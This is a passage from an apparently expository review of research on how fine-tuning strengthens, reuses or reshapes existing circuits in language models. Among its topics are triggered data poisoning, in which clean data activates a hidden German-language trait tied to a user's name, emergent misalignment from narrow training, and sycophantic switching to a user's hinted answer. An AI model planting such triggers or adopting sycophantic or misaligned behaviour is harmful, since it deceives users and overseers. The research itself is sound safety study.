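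Some of the clearest evidence comes from a toy task. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, trained small transformers to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one version, 99.9 per cent of the counting examples in pre-training asked for the letter a and only 0.1 per cent for b. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count b, using strings with exactly one more b than a:

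$$r(x, b) = r(x, a) + 1$$

where $r(x, o)$ is the number of times the letter $o$ occurs in the string $x$. A model can fit these examples by counting b, or by counting a and adding one. On "abbt" both methods give 2. On "bbbt" the first gives 3 and the second gives 1.

Models that had hardly ever counted b in pre-training generally did well only on test strings with the extra b, as expected if they were counting a instead. Models with more practice at b learned to count it properly, even when most, but not all, of the fine-tuning strings fitted the shortcut. So models learned different rules from the same examples, depending on what they could already do.

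Jain and colleagues describe the shortcut as $g(f(x))$, where $f$ is the old skill of counting a's and $g$ is a small addition that they call a wrapper. If the old skill is still there, removing the wrapper should bring it back. They searched for the neurons whose removal most improved counting a's, and found that deleting 5 to 15 of them restored the skill, while counting b's got worse. They could also read the number of a's from the model's intermediate activations with a linear formula. Both results were clearest when fine-tuning used a hundredth of the pre-training learning rate. At a tenth of the pre-training rate, the number of a's was harder to read in models with little practice at counting b's.

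They also trained the fine-tuned models to count a again. Models with a lot of earlier training on counting b recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those with little, which had learned the wrapper, took about 3,000. A comparison model that had only learned to count b needed 4,500 steps, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. The speed advantage over the comparison model was therefore smallest in the models where pruning gives the best evidence of a wrapper.

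A more realistic test used small models that write children's stories. The researchers fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, and in one version only 12 per cent of stories still had one. Thirty steps of training to write twists again raised this to 56 per cent. A control model that had never seen twists also started at 12 per cent but reached only 31 per cent in the same number of steps. It had caught up after 3,000 steps, so the hidden skill gave only a head start. Jain and colleagues infer that safety training may also be a wrapper, which later training on something unrelated could remove by accident. This is plausible, but experiments on counting letters and writing twists can't establish it.

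### The same circuit after fine-tuning

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied Llama-7B, a full-sized language model for its time. They used the box task described earlier, with seven objects in seven boxes. Llama answered 66 per cent correctly, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic answered 82 per cent correctly, although that training had nothing to do with boxes.

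To find the circuit, the researchers ran Llama on a second prompt with different boxes and objects. They copied activations from that run into the original one along a single path between two parts of the model, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Working backwards from the output, they found 72 attention heads in four groups. The first group gathers information where the box first appears in the list. The second works out the position of the right object, the third carries that position to the end of the prompt, and the fourth attends to the object at that position and copies it to the output. When the researchers copied activations from a prompt whose answer was the third object into one whose answer was the first, the model tended to name the third.

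They then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, replacing every other attention head's output with its average.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, full fine-tuning | 82% | 72% |

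The original heads accounted for at least 88 per cent of each fine-tuned model's accuracy, while random sets of the same size had almost no accuracy. When the researchers searched for circuits in the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found about 175 heads in each, roughly the original 72 plus others that served the same functions. Fine-tuning had apparently kept the old method and added heads to it.

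To find out where the improvement came from, Prakash and colleagues patched activations between models:

1. They gave Llama and a fine-tuned version the same prompt.
2. They copied the output of one group of heads from the fine-tuned model into the same heads in Llama.
3. They let Llama finish the computation and checked its answer.

When activations from the fine-tuned model's object-fetching heads were copied into Llama, its accuracy rose to match the fine-tuned model's. Copying activations from the heads that carry the position also helped considerably. Llama could use the copied activations, so the two models must represent this information in much the same way. The fetching heads may not be the part that improved most, because they come last in the circuit and their output also reflects any earlier improvement. The circuit includes only attention heads, and the researchers left all the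 blocks of neurons in place, so they could have missed new computations there.

### Stronger heads, and heads that change sides

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small directly on the name task described earlier, in which the model must complete a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. The right name's lead over the wrong one rose from about 3.6 logits to 6.3 after one pass through the data and 26.8 after 100. The circuit grew only slightly, from 1.9 per cent of the model after the first pass to 2.7 per cent after the hundredth. Most of the gain came from heads already in the circuit. At the end of training, the original circuit alone came within 0.4 logits of the enlarged one.

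Some of the new members took on roles that other heads already had. One backup head, which in the original model mattered mainly when the name movers were missing, began to act as a name mover itself, and its direct contribution to the right name rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Training also strengthened the heads that push against the right name, so gradient steps evidently don't strengthen only the parts that a human engineer would choose.

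The researchers then trained the model on faulty data. In one set, each sentence ended with a random name that had not appeared before. After three passes, the model completed "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave milk to" with these scores:

| Name | Logit |
|---|---|
| Mary | 21.70 |
| Elizabeth | 21.40 |
| Melissa | 21.34 |

The model still ranked Mary first, so its top answer didn't reveal any change, but the name movers could no longer copy the right name. In another set, each sentence ended with the repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". Within five passes, the model's preference for the right name fell from about 3.6 logits to −11.1, so it strongly favoured the wrong name. The name movers now promoted the repeated name, and the heads that had suppressed the right name now suppressed the repeated one instead.

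Most of the change was in the heads of the original circuit, and Chhabra and colleagues found no new mechanism for producing wrong answers. A model can therefore keep the same parts but behave differently, because training can reverse what a part does. A few passes over correct data restored the original roles and made them stronger than before. This recovery is weaker evidence that a skill survived than the pruning of the letter-counting models, since the correct data could also have taught the task afresh. The researchers found the same overall pattern in a second task, naming a number larger than a given one, but in the same small model.

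### Circuits that move

Other experiments found much more change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed circuits in two models with 7 and 8 billion weights during full fine-tuning. Their measure adds up how much the importance of each connection changes:

$$\mathrm{CD} = \sum_{i \to j} \left| I_{ij}(\theta) - I_{ij}(\theta') \right|$$

where $I_{ij}$ is the effect on the output of disrupting the connection from part $i$ to part $j$, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after training. The circuits changed a great deal, especially in the attention heads, and this was so even for a task on which the model was over 85 per cent accurate beforehand. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning adds and removes connections, mainly in the middle layers. There is even some evidence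 that full fine-tuning can build a dedicated circuit for a narrow behaviour, which *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports for insecure code in a model with 32 billion weights.

Part of the conflict may come from how the distance between circuits is measured. If training doubled the effect of every connection in a circuit and changed nothing else, the distance would be large, but the model would still use the same method. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Navigating by Old Maps* also found that many important parts had been replaced by others. The replacements may do the same jobs, as the additional heads in the arithmetic models did, and a search can find several circuits for one task even in a model that hasn't changed. So there is good evidence that fine-tuning moves computations around, but weaker evidence that it changes the computations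 themselves. In either case, a developer who trains only the parts that currently matter may be training the wrong ones.

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, give a rough idea of how much reuse can explain. Before fine-tuning a model to rely on evidence in the prompt, they found a direction in its activations associated with this behaviour. Subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models suppressed the improvement. Adding it to the original model recovered 35 per cent of the gain from the most effective training method, at a strength that passed their checks for side effects. The model already had something useful before fine-tuning, but strengthening this one direction achieved much less than training did.

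Larger changes to behaviour are harder to analyse. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared models of 7 and 32 billion weights before and after training to reason at length. They approximated the changes in the blocks of neurons with a large set of features, each active on only a few tokens. In the smaller model, about 9 per cent of the features were obviously connected with reasoning, while most concerned ordinary language or technical content. They traced the habit of writing words such as "wait" to 2.5 per cent of the features, which relied heavily on computations in the original model. Removing these features more than halved the length of the answers without reducing accuracy on three of four tests. But putting the original neuron blocks back into the trained model removed nearly all its reasoning behaviour. Hu and colleagues also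 caution that a feature marks where the computation changed but doesn't show whether what it uses was new.

Reuse also depends on what the model learned in pre-training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that if pre-training leaves a model weak at retrieving and combining information, a short period of fine-tuning does not fix this, and full fine-tuning works only if it lasts about as long as pre-training did. When the model already has the skill, learning takes much less training. Lin (2024) taught GPT-2 an unfamiliar decision task in *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, and found that an untrained copy needed ten times as many examples to reach the same accuracy. The fine-tuned model depended on heads in its later layers with general-purpose attention patterns, while the copy trained from scratch depended on heads in the first layer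 that attended to the numbers in the prompt.

The closest test of competing ways to solve a problem is *Select and Improve* (2026), which used reinforcement learning on small models that had already learned more than one pattern of reasoning. It found that training led the models to use the pattern that suited each problem. When the researchers changed the mix of problems, the share of each pattern changed to match, and accuracy was nearly perfect in every case. One pattern became more common overall only because more problems called for it.

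### Traces of the training topic

Fine-tuning can also leave a change that is present on almost any input. Minder, Dumas and colleagues demonstrated this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the training topic, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

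$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x} \left( h^{\text{ft}}_j(x) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x) \right)$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the activation in the middle layer at token $j$ of the text $x$. Then they added a multiple of this difference to the fine-tuned model at every token while it answered ordinary requests. For example, they asked a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. With the difference added, it wrote about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

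The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven starting models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Some had been trained on false facts or bad advice, one had been trained to express a love of cats, and others had been trained to hide a secret word. An AI agent then tried to work out what each model's training had been about. With the activation differences and up to five questions to the models, it identified the general aim in 91 per cent of cases. An agent without the differences managed 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. The first agent's answers also scored highly for detail in 30 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent for the second.

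The likely reason is that every training example was about the same topic. A model can lower its loss on such data by making the topic more prominent everywhere, much as the model in the refusal example could learn simply to refuse more often. Minder and colleagues tested this by restoring the original activation along the direction of the difference and leaving the rest alone:

$$\tilde{h} = P h^{\text{base}} + (I - P) h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\bar{\delta}^{T}}{\lVert\bar{\delta}\rVert^2}$$

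This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested, so the shift had helped there. It lowered the loss on ordinary text in two of the three, so the shift was harmful there. The third model's activations had changed so much overall that the result was hard to interpret.

Such uniform training sets probably exaggerate the effect. *Narrow finetuning is different* describes a researcher who taught models false facts and found that the models brought these up in barely related conversations. Training on a mixture of the same documents and generic text still taught the false facts, but made them less prominent. In the experiments by Minder and colleagues, adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 documents about a false fact greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the score for naming the topic but none of the specific false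 facts. In one small Llama model, though, mixing also weakened the false belief, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning less. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, and training on a specialist field left a partial one.

The size of these traces is therefore much more relevant to narrow research experiments, and to customers who fine-tune on a single kind of data, than to the broad training of commercial models. The traces also don't show whether fine-tuning reused a representation of the topic that the model already had. The fluent text suggests that it did, but the researchers added the difference only to the fine-tuned model, not the original, which might have responded differently.

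### What else the reused part does

If fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing parts, its effects on other inputs depend on what else those parts do. The arithmetic models got better at keeping track of boxes because their training improved heads that the box task also used. Such side effects can also be unwelcome. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied models that answer a multiple-choice question correctly but switch to a wrong option when the user adds a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, resetting eight attention heads to the state they had without the hint reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the switches, across four kinds of hint. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8 per cent.

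Most of the pre-trained models already followed hints in plain text. In chat format they rarely answered correctly, so they had few correct answers that a hint could change. Fine-tuning one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering requests, none containing a hint, made it follow hints in chat format at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Two hundred examples of computer code had nearly the same effect. This could not have been predicted from the examples, because the behaviour came from attention heads that had formed in pre-training and that the chat format now brought into use. Even without fine-tuning, adding eight turns of unrelated dialogue before the question raised hint-following from 22 to 69 per cent on a selected set of questions.

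Later training can strengthen such parts selectively. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that post-training more than doubled the effect of the ten heads that most strongly carried a user's stated opinion, but barely changed the heads that retrieve the answer.

These tasks are all small, involving letters, boxes, names or multiple-choice options. Researchers can trace them because the answers are short and easy to check. Many of the models are also tiny by present standards. If fine-tuning reuses a part with broader effects, such as a direction that represents a whole persona, a narrow lesson might affect behaviour much more widely. It may also be impossible to suppress a part's bad effects without losing its good ones. When Gupta, Zhang and Jin reduced a small model's attention to the hint to a tenth of its normal level, they removed 75 per cent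 of the answer switches caused by wrong hints, but also 76 per cent of the accuracy added by correct hints.

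## What decides which solution the examples strengthen

Several of a model's existing computations may fit the fine-tuning examples, and several factors affect which of them fine-tuning strengthens. The data rule out computations that don't fit. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights, reaches some of the remaining computations sooner than others. Pre-training determines which computations exist and how well developed they are, and a method such as LoRA limits how the weights can change. An experiment can show the effect of one of these factors only if it holds the others fixed.

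### What the data exclude

A small regression shows how this works. Suppose a model predicts how strongly some trait, such as answering in German, should appear in a response. It has two inputs: a task feature $t$, which stands for the kind of request, and a trigger feature $s$, which stands for a detail such as a name in the prompt. The model multiplies each by a weight and adds the results:

$$\hat{y} = w_t\,t + w_s\,s$$

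Every training example contains both features, with $t = 3$, $s = 1$ and a target of 1. The task feature is larger because a type of request probably affects the activations more than a single name does. A perfect fit requires $3w_t + w_s = 1$, which many pairs of weights satisfy.

| $w_t$ | $w_s$ | $w_t^2 + w_s^2$ | Output for the trigger alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333 | 0 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
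| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest weights that fit are $w_t = 0.3$ and $w_s = 0.1$. Substituting $w_s = 1 - 3w_t$ into the sum of squares gives $10w_t^2 - 6w_t + 1$, which is lowest at $w_t = 0.3$. Gradient descent from zero ends at the same place, because every step changes $w_t$ three times as much as $w_s$. On a new prompt with the trigger but a different task, the output is only 0.1, so the trait hardly appears.

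Adding clean examples that have the task but not the trigger, with a target of 0, requires $3w_t = 0$, so $w_t$ must be 0 and $w_s$ must be 1. The trigger alone now gives the full output of 1, ten times what it gave before, even though none of the added examples contains the trait or the trigger.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found this effect in real models. Their main experiment used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though nothing in them visibly relates to the trait. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael, which produced 5,000 lists with no German words. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on these "poisoned" lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 "clean" lists, which the model had written without the German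 instruction for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on the mixture answered 72 per cent of ordinary questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it did not.

Longer training does not explain the difference. The same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, and with twenty times as many poisoned lists the rate of German was at most 4 per cent. The trigger was essential, because removing the names from all the examples reduced the rate to zero in all nine settings, including some where it had exceeded 90 per cent.

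Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in three quite different settings:

| Behaviour, measured with the trigger present | Poisoned examples only | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B writes like a person of the 19th century, after training on obsolete bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-8B gives misaligned answers, after training on answers that game a scoring rule | 6.7% | 15.7% |
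| A small image classifier reads other digits as 7, after training on mislabelled digits with a white patch | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The misalignment result matters most for safety. Each poisoned example carried an instruction to do whatever made a grading script pass. Developers add such instructions to limit where a model applies the bad behaviour it learns, a technique known as inoculation prompting. The clean examples were the untrained model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary instruction. After training on 970 poisoned examples, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7 per cent of unrelated questions under the grading instruction, against 4.3 per cent for the untrained model. When clean examples replaced four fifths of the poisoned ones, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent under the grading instruction but was 4.5 per cent under the ordinary one. A developer who tested the poisoned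 examples on their own would therefore have found almost nothing wrong with them. The researchers averaged the worst point of each of three runs, so 15.7 per cent probably overstates the usual rate, but they measured both mixtures the same way.

To explain these results, Clarke and colleagues propose a regression like the one above, with a penalty on large weights that keeps the model close to its starting point. For $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the trait that appears on an ordinary prompt containing the trigger is

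$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

The constants $a$ and $c$ set how large the penalty is for attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The task is the larger feature and needs a smaller weight, so $a$ is much smaller than $c$. $q$ runs from 0, for clean examples unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, for the same task without the trigger. With features of size 3 and 1, $c$ is nine times $a$. If the penalty is tiny, $L$ is then $1/(1+9) = 0.1$ without clean examples and almost 1 with them, as in the hand calculation. The paper's illustration uses $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, so 5,000 poisoned examples give $L = 0.03$, and adding 100,000 clean ones raises it to 0.76. The match with the observed 72 per cent means little, since the researchers picked the constants to illustrate the shape of the curve.

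The formula's other predictions are better tests. It implies that unrelated clean data should not help, and general instruction data left the German rate at zero. In the misalignment experiment, the rate was 15.7 per cent with closely matched clean examples, between 7.6 and 9.7 per cent with three common instruction datasets, and 6.0 per cent with school mathematics problems. The formula also implies that too few poisoned examples will fail however much clean data accompanies them, and Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples.

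The models' activations also provide some evidence. If training on poisoned lists alone links the trait to the task, it should shift the activations slightly towards German on every prompt. In one model trained this way, the shift along the German direction at a late layer was 100 units for prompts with Michael and 51 for prompts with other names. In a model trained on the mixture, it was 600 units for prompts with Michael and close to zero for the others. For comparison, an explicit instruction to answer in German shifts the original model's activations by 736 units. So the poisoned lists taught the first model something, but too weakly to show in its answers.

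The regression implies that poisoned examples alone should never be enough to teach the trait, yet 50,000 of them were enough for Gemma-3-4b, a smaller model, to learn it. The regression also leaves out the optimiser, which mattered a good deal. Still, the experiments firmly establish that the effect of an example depends on the rest of the training set.

### What is cheap for the optimiser

Plain gradient descent ends at weights of 0.3 and 0.1, but not every optimiser does. Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. In the regression with both features always present, this makes the two weights grow equally until each reaches 0.25. The trigger alone then produces an output of 0.25 instead of 0.1. The optimiser causes the whole difference, because the examples, the loss and the starting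 point are the same as before.

Clarke and colleagues saw a much larger difference in practice. Gemma-3-4b, trained on equal numbers of poisoned and clean lists with AdamW, answered in German 88 to 98 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael. With plain gradient descent on small batches, it never answered in German at any of three learning rates. In the bird-name experiment, plain gradient descent did teach the 19th-century persona, but the rate was 8.8 per cent with the trigger and 10.1 per cent without it, so the persona did not depend on the trigger. This is roughly what we would expect from the regression, since plain gradient descent is slow to increase the weight on a weak feature. But the researchers could not rule out that the runs with plain gradient descent simply needed more training.

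Changing the schedule by which the learning rate rises and falls during training has had much less effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, a dataset that makes models broadly misaligned. They looked for a schedule that would lead to a narrower solution, one that predicts the risky advice equally well but answers everything else better. None of the 29 schedules they tried did so, whether the learning rate declined smoothly or repeatedly rose and fell.

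The measure was the largest advantage in alignment score that any run had over another run with a higher training loss. On 24 questions, this advantage was about 16 points out of 100, but it shrank steadily as the researchers added questions, and on 320 questions about harmful topics it was 1.5 points. Most of the apparent advantage was therefore noise. On those 320 questions, the correlation between training loss and alignment score was 0.84, so runs that fitted the financial advice better tended to behave worse elsewhere.

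That null result shows only that changing the size and timing of the steps, across 29 schedules, did not lead training to a narrow solution for one model and one dataset. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, described earlier, reports that a narrow solution to such data exists. Many of the schedules produced very similar loss curves, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may all have arrived at the same solution. All the runs also used LoRA, started from the same weights and reduced the same loss. If those weights already make the broad solution much easier to reach, we would not expect a different schedule to matter much.

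### What pre-training left available

Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of pre-training in the fine-tuned models. On the larger question sets, fine-tuned models tended to score badly on the same questions as the pre-trained models they came from, with an average correlation of about 0.3. The activations a question produced before the narrow fine-tuning predicted between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in later scores. This is weak evidence about cause, because some questions will draw harmful answers from almost any model. A better test applies the same fine-tuning to models that differ only in their pre-training.

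The checkpoints of a single pre-training run offer one way to do that. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that developers save during training. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints of the Olmo 3 models on prompts in which an easy pattern and the real task give different answers. In the "answer+1" test, the prompt contains solved sums whose answers run in sequence, such as 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3. The model must work out 68 − 60. It answers 4 if it continues the sequence and 8 if it does the subtraction.

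During pre-training, a model can move abruptly in and out of relying on the easy pattern, rather than growing out of it gradually. OLMo3-32B scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call such swings mode-hopping, and found them in several other tests. In one, the prompt gave about 90 unremarkable facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as the name of his dog, and asked questions as if to the person described. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, the model named Hitler about 90 per cent of the time, but its accuracy on follow-up questions that depended on his identity, such as the name of his doctor, swung between 20 and 95 per cent at neighbouring checkpoints.

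The researchers tested several ordinary explanations for the swings:

| Explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All the model's scores fluctuate | Ten common benchmarks throughout pre-training | Scores stayed stable |
| Right-or-wrong scoring exaggerates small changes | Probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one | The swings remained |
| Each training step jolts the model | One more step, with various batch sizes and learning rates | Almost no change |
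| The weights oscillate around a better average | Averaging the weights of five checkpoints | The swings shrank but did not disappear |

The models were trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as a standard formula recommends for their size, so lack of training does not explain the swings either. The data came in random order, so no change of topic coincided with the swings.

In these tests, the model may contain both computations all along, with a modest change in their relative strength deciding the answer. This would fit the account of rival solution routes at least as well as a sudden change in the whole model would. A single training step changes little, but the checkpoints in the "answer+1" example are 20 billion tokens apart. Probabilities can also swing widely when the scores behind them (logits) move only moderately. If the right answer leads the wrong one by 2 logits, it gets 88 per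 cent of the probability that the two share, and if it trails by 2 it gets 12 per cent. The swings also differed between similar tasks. In a test where the prompt reversed the labels "positive" and "negative", their correlation between two collections of film reviews was only 0.43.

Wen and colleagues propose that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of pre-training determines which ones dominate. They inferred the circuits from behaviour without tracing them, but they tested the role of the text directly by continuing to train one checkpoint on three selections of pre-training data. The model's "answer+1" score kept swinging when it trained on random text. The model settled on the easy pattern when it trained on text chosen because it had favoured that pattern in the original run, and on doing the sums when the text was chosen for the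 opposite reason. The experiment was small and used only one test, but it supports a causal role for the data, which the swings alone cannot, because the researchers changed the data and observed the result.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the starting checkpoint. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned successive pre-training checkpoints on the same insecure code, some became more likely to choose misaligned answers and others slightly less likely, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly over the course of pre-training. The examples alone therefore cannot determine even the direction of the effect.

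Two late checkpoints show that this can matter for useful abilities too. The researchers chose one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did consistently well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did consistently badly. After the same training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8 per cent. The researchers also fine-tuned both checkpoints on 49,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 safety examples, then tried to obtain harmful answers by writing the first words of a compliant reply for the model to continue. The earlier checkpoint resisted 53 per cent of the time and the later one 21 per cent. The earlier checkpoint also generalised better than the finished pre-trained model. Further pre-training had therefore made the model a worse starting point for these purposes, even though its in-distribution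 results improved. It is less certain that the tests can pick good checkpoints in general, because the comparison covers only a handful from one run.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, came closer to isolating the cause. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The training data contained no coordinates, so each model had to form its own internal map. The models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, and their final losses were within 5 per cent of each other.

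The researchers then fine-tuned every model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the training examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test questions mixed cities from the two groups. Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50 per cent, although the typical model scored 89 per cent on new questions of the kind it had trained on. Neither that score nor the pre-training loss reliably predicted which models would generalise well. Of the 27 models with the lowest pre-training loss, only 2 were among the 15 that generalised best. Changing the order of the fine-tuning examples made much less difference than changing the pre-training run, except for models near the borderline.

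This resembles the sorting experiments, in which the scale of the starting weights determined which solution a model learned, but here the starting weights alone did not determine the result. When Yang and Park combined the starting weights of one run with the data order of another, neither the weights nor the order from a good run was enough to reproduce its result.

To find out whether the internal map was responsible, they intervened on it. Supplying a model with the true coordinates of each city, in a form it could use at every layer after the first, raised accuracy on mixed questions from 17 to 90 per cent. Shuffling the coordinates among the cities left it at 17, so the benefit came from the correct geometry and not from having a label for each city. Next they copied the map of a model that generalised well, the teacher, into models that did not. They trained the recipient to reduce

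$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RD}}(\theta) = \lVert h_5(x;\theta) - h_5(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}}) \rVert^2$$

where $h_5(x;\theta)$ stands for the activations after the fifth layer on ordinary pre-training text $x$. They kept this term during the later fine-tuning. Two poor models rose to 28 and 27 per cent. Training a recipient to copy the teacher's outputs instead brought the two models' predictions closer together but left accuracy at 7 per cent.

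That comparison is strong evidence that the representation causes the difference, because copying activations helped and copying behaviour did not. It does not show which property of the representation matters, and 28 per cent is far below the 90 per cent that the true coordinates made possible. Yang and Park repeated the transfer in two small language models. They taught the models invented facts about people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts. In Pythia-160M, copying the activations of a better pre-training run at a deep layer raised accuracy from 22 to 40 per cent, while holding the model near its own original activations raised it only to 26 per cent. Copying from an early layer added nothing. It is not known whether commercial-scale pre-training runs vary this much, because hardly anyone can afford to repeat them.

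The same study found that models that generalised poorly tended to change their weights more during fine-tuning. When the researchers penalised changes to the map, models with a good map could still learn the task, but models with a poor map could no longer fit even the training questions well. Without the penalty, these models had fitted the examples by reshaping their maps. Good training results can therefore mislead, because a low fine-tuning loss may mean either that the model already had what the task needed or that training distorted something else to fit the examples.

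Pre-training can also affect whether two skills share parts of the model. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a short string, with solved examples in the prompt showing which to copy. Some models saw both tasks equally often throughout. For others, one task made up 90 per cent of the data at the beginning and 50 per cent by the end. All 100 models with the uneven start learned both tasks, compared with 22 of the 100 with the even mixture.

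The researchers then fine-tuned the successful models to refuse one task and perform the other, a small-scale version of the refusal example from the beginning. Models trained on the even mixture also began to refuse the permitted task, especially early in fine-tuning. Models whose training started with an uneven mixture mostly refused only the task they were supposed to refuse.

Ablation suggests that refusal training can spread from one task to the other through a part of the model that both use, and that separate parts help to contain it. In the models from the even mixture, replacing the second attention layer's output with its average cut accuracy to 52 per cent on copying the first symbol and 43 per cent on copying the last. In the models that had started with mostly last-symbol examples, it cut accuracy on the first symbol to 2 per cent but left the last at 99, because those models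 handled the last symbol mainly in a block of neurons. Further tests showed that the refusals ran through whichever parts had carried out the tasks before.

The uneven schedule also gave one task more practice overall, so order was not the only difference between the groups. A second experiment, with an artificial language, avoided this problem by keeping the total share of rule-breaking sentences about the same. Some models saw few such sentences at first and many later, while others saw a constant 40 per cent. All then trained only on rule-following sentences. Afterwards, both groups wrote almost entirely correct sentences of their own, but when a prompt called for a rule, models from the constant mixture were more likely to break it. The order of pre-training can therefore affect a model in ways that ordinary samples of its output do not reveal. But these models were very small and had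 only a few rules to learn, whereas a large model learns thousands of overlapping skills from text that nobody has sorted into tasks.

### How much the fine-tuning method can change

Developers have more control over the fine-tuning method than over a model's pre-training, and the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning can make a clear difference. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* compares the two on Qwen2.5-32B, using the same examples, prompt format and number of steps. The table shows how often the version of the model already trained to follow instructions gave coherent and misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

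| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.25% | 1.0% |

The figures for insecure code combine four training runs, and the others come from one run each. The difference for insecure code also appeared in a fifth run, but LoRA had no effect in one of the five. When both methods used the same software and learning rate, the difference remained, at 3.5 per cent for LoRA and 0.12 per cent for full fine-tuning. With bad medical advice, however, the method hardly mattered.

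The proposed explanation is that LoRA can change the weights in only a limited number of ways, so it reuses something the model already has, while full fine-tuning has enough freedom to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code. To look for signs of this, the researchers pushed the original model's activations along a direction associated with misaligned answers. This lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, while a random direction had almost no effect. After full fine-tuning, the slope was only −0.004, so the direction no longer helped. But in the original model, the slope for secure code was −0.37, and training on secure code does not make the model misaligned. Most of the apparent shortcut may therefore come from something the two kinds of code have in common.

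Two further experiments help to exclude other explanations for why full fine-tuning avoided misalignment. The first tested whether it did so simply because it moved the weights further. When the researchers penalised distance from the original weights, the model no longer wrote insecure code, but misalignment never rose above about 1 per cent. The second tested whether full fine-tuning made the model misaligned early on and corrected it later. Misalignment was at or below 0.75 per cent at every checkpoint throughout training.

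In LoRA, the rank $r$ sets how many directions of change each added matrix allows. Misalignment after training on insecure code fell from 10.4 per cent at rank 1 to 7.4 at rank 8, 5.1 at rank 32 and 1.3 at rank 64. That fits the explanation, but higher-rank adapters also reached a lower training loss, so the trend may partly reflect how thoroughly they had learned the task. In the financial-advice experiments, by contrast, a lower loss went with worse behaviour elsewhere.

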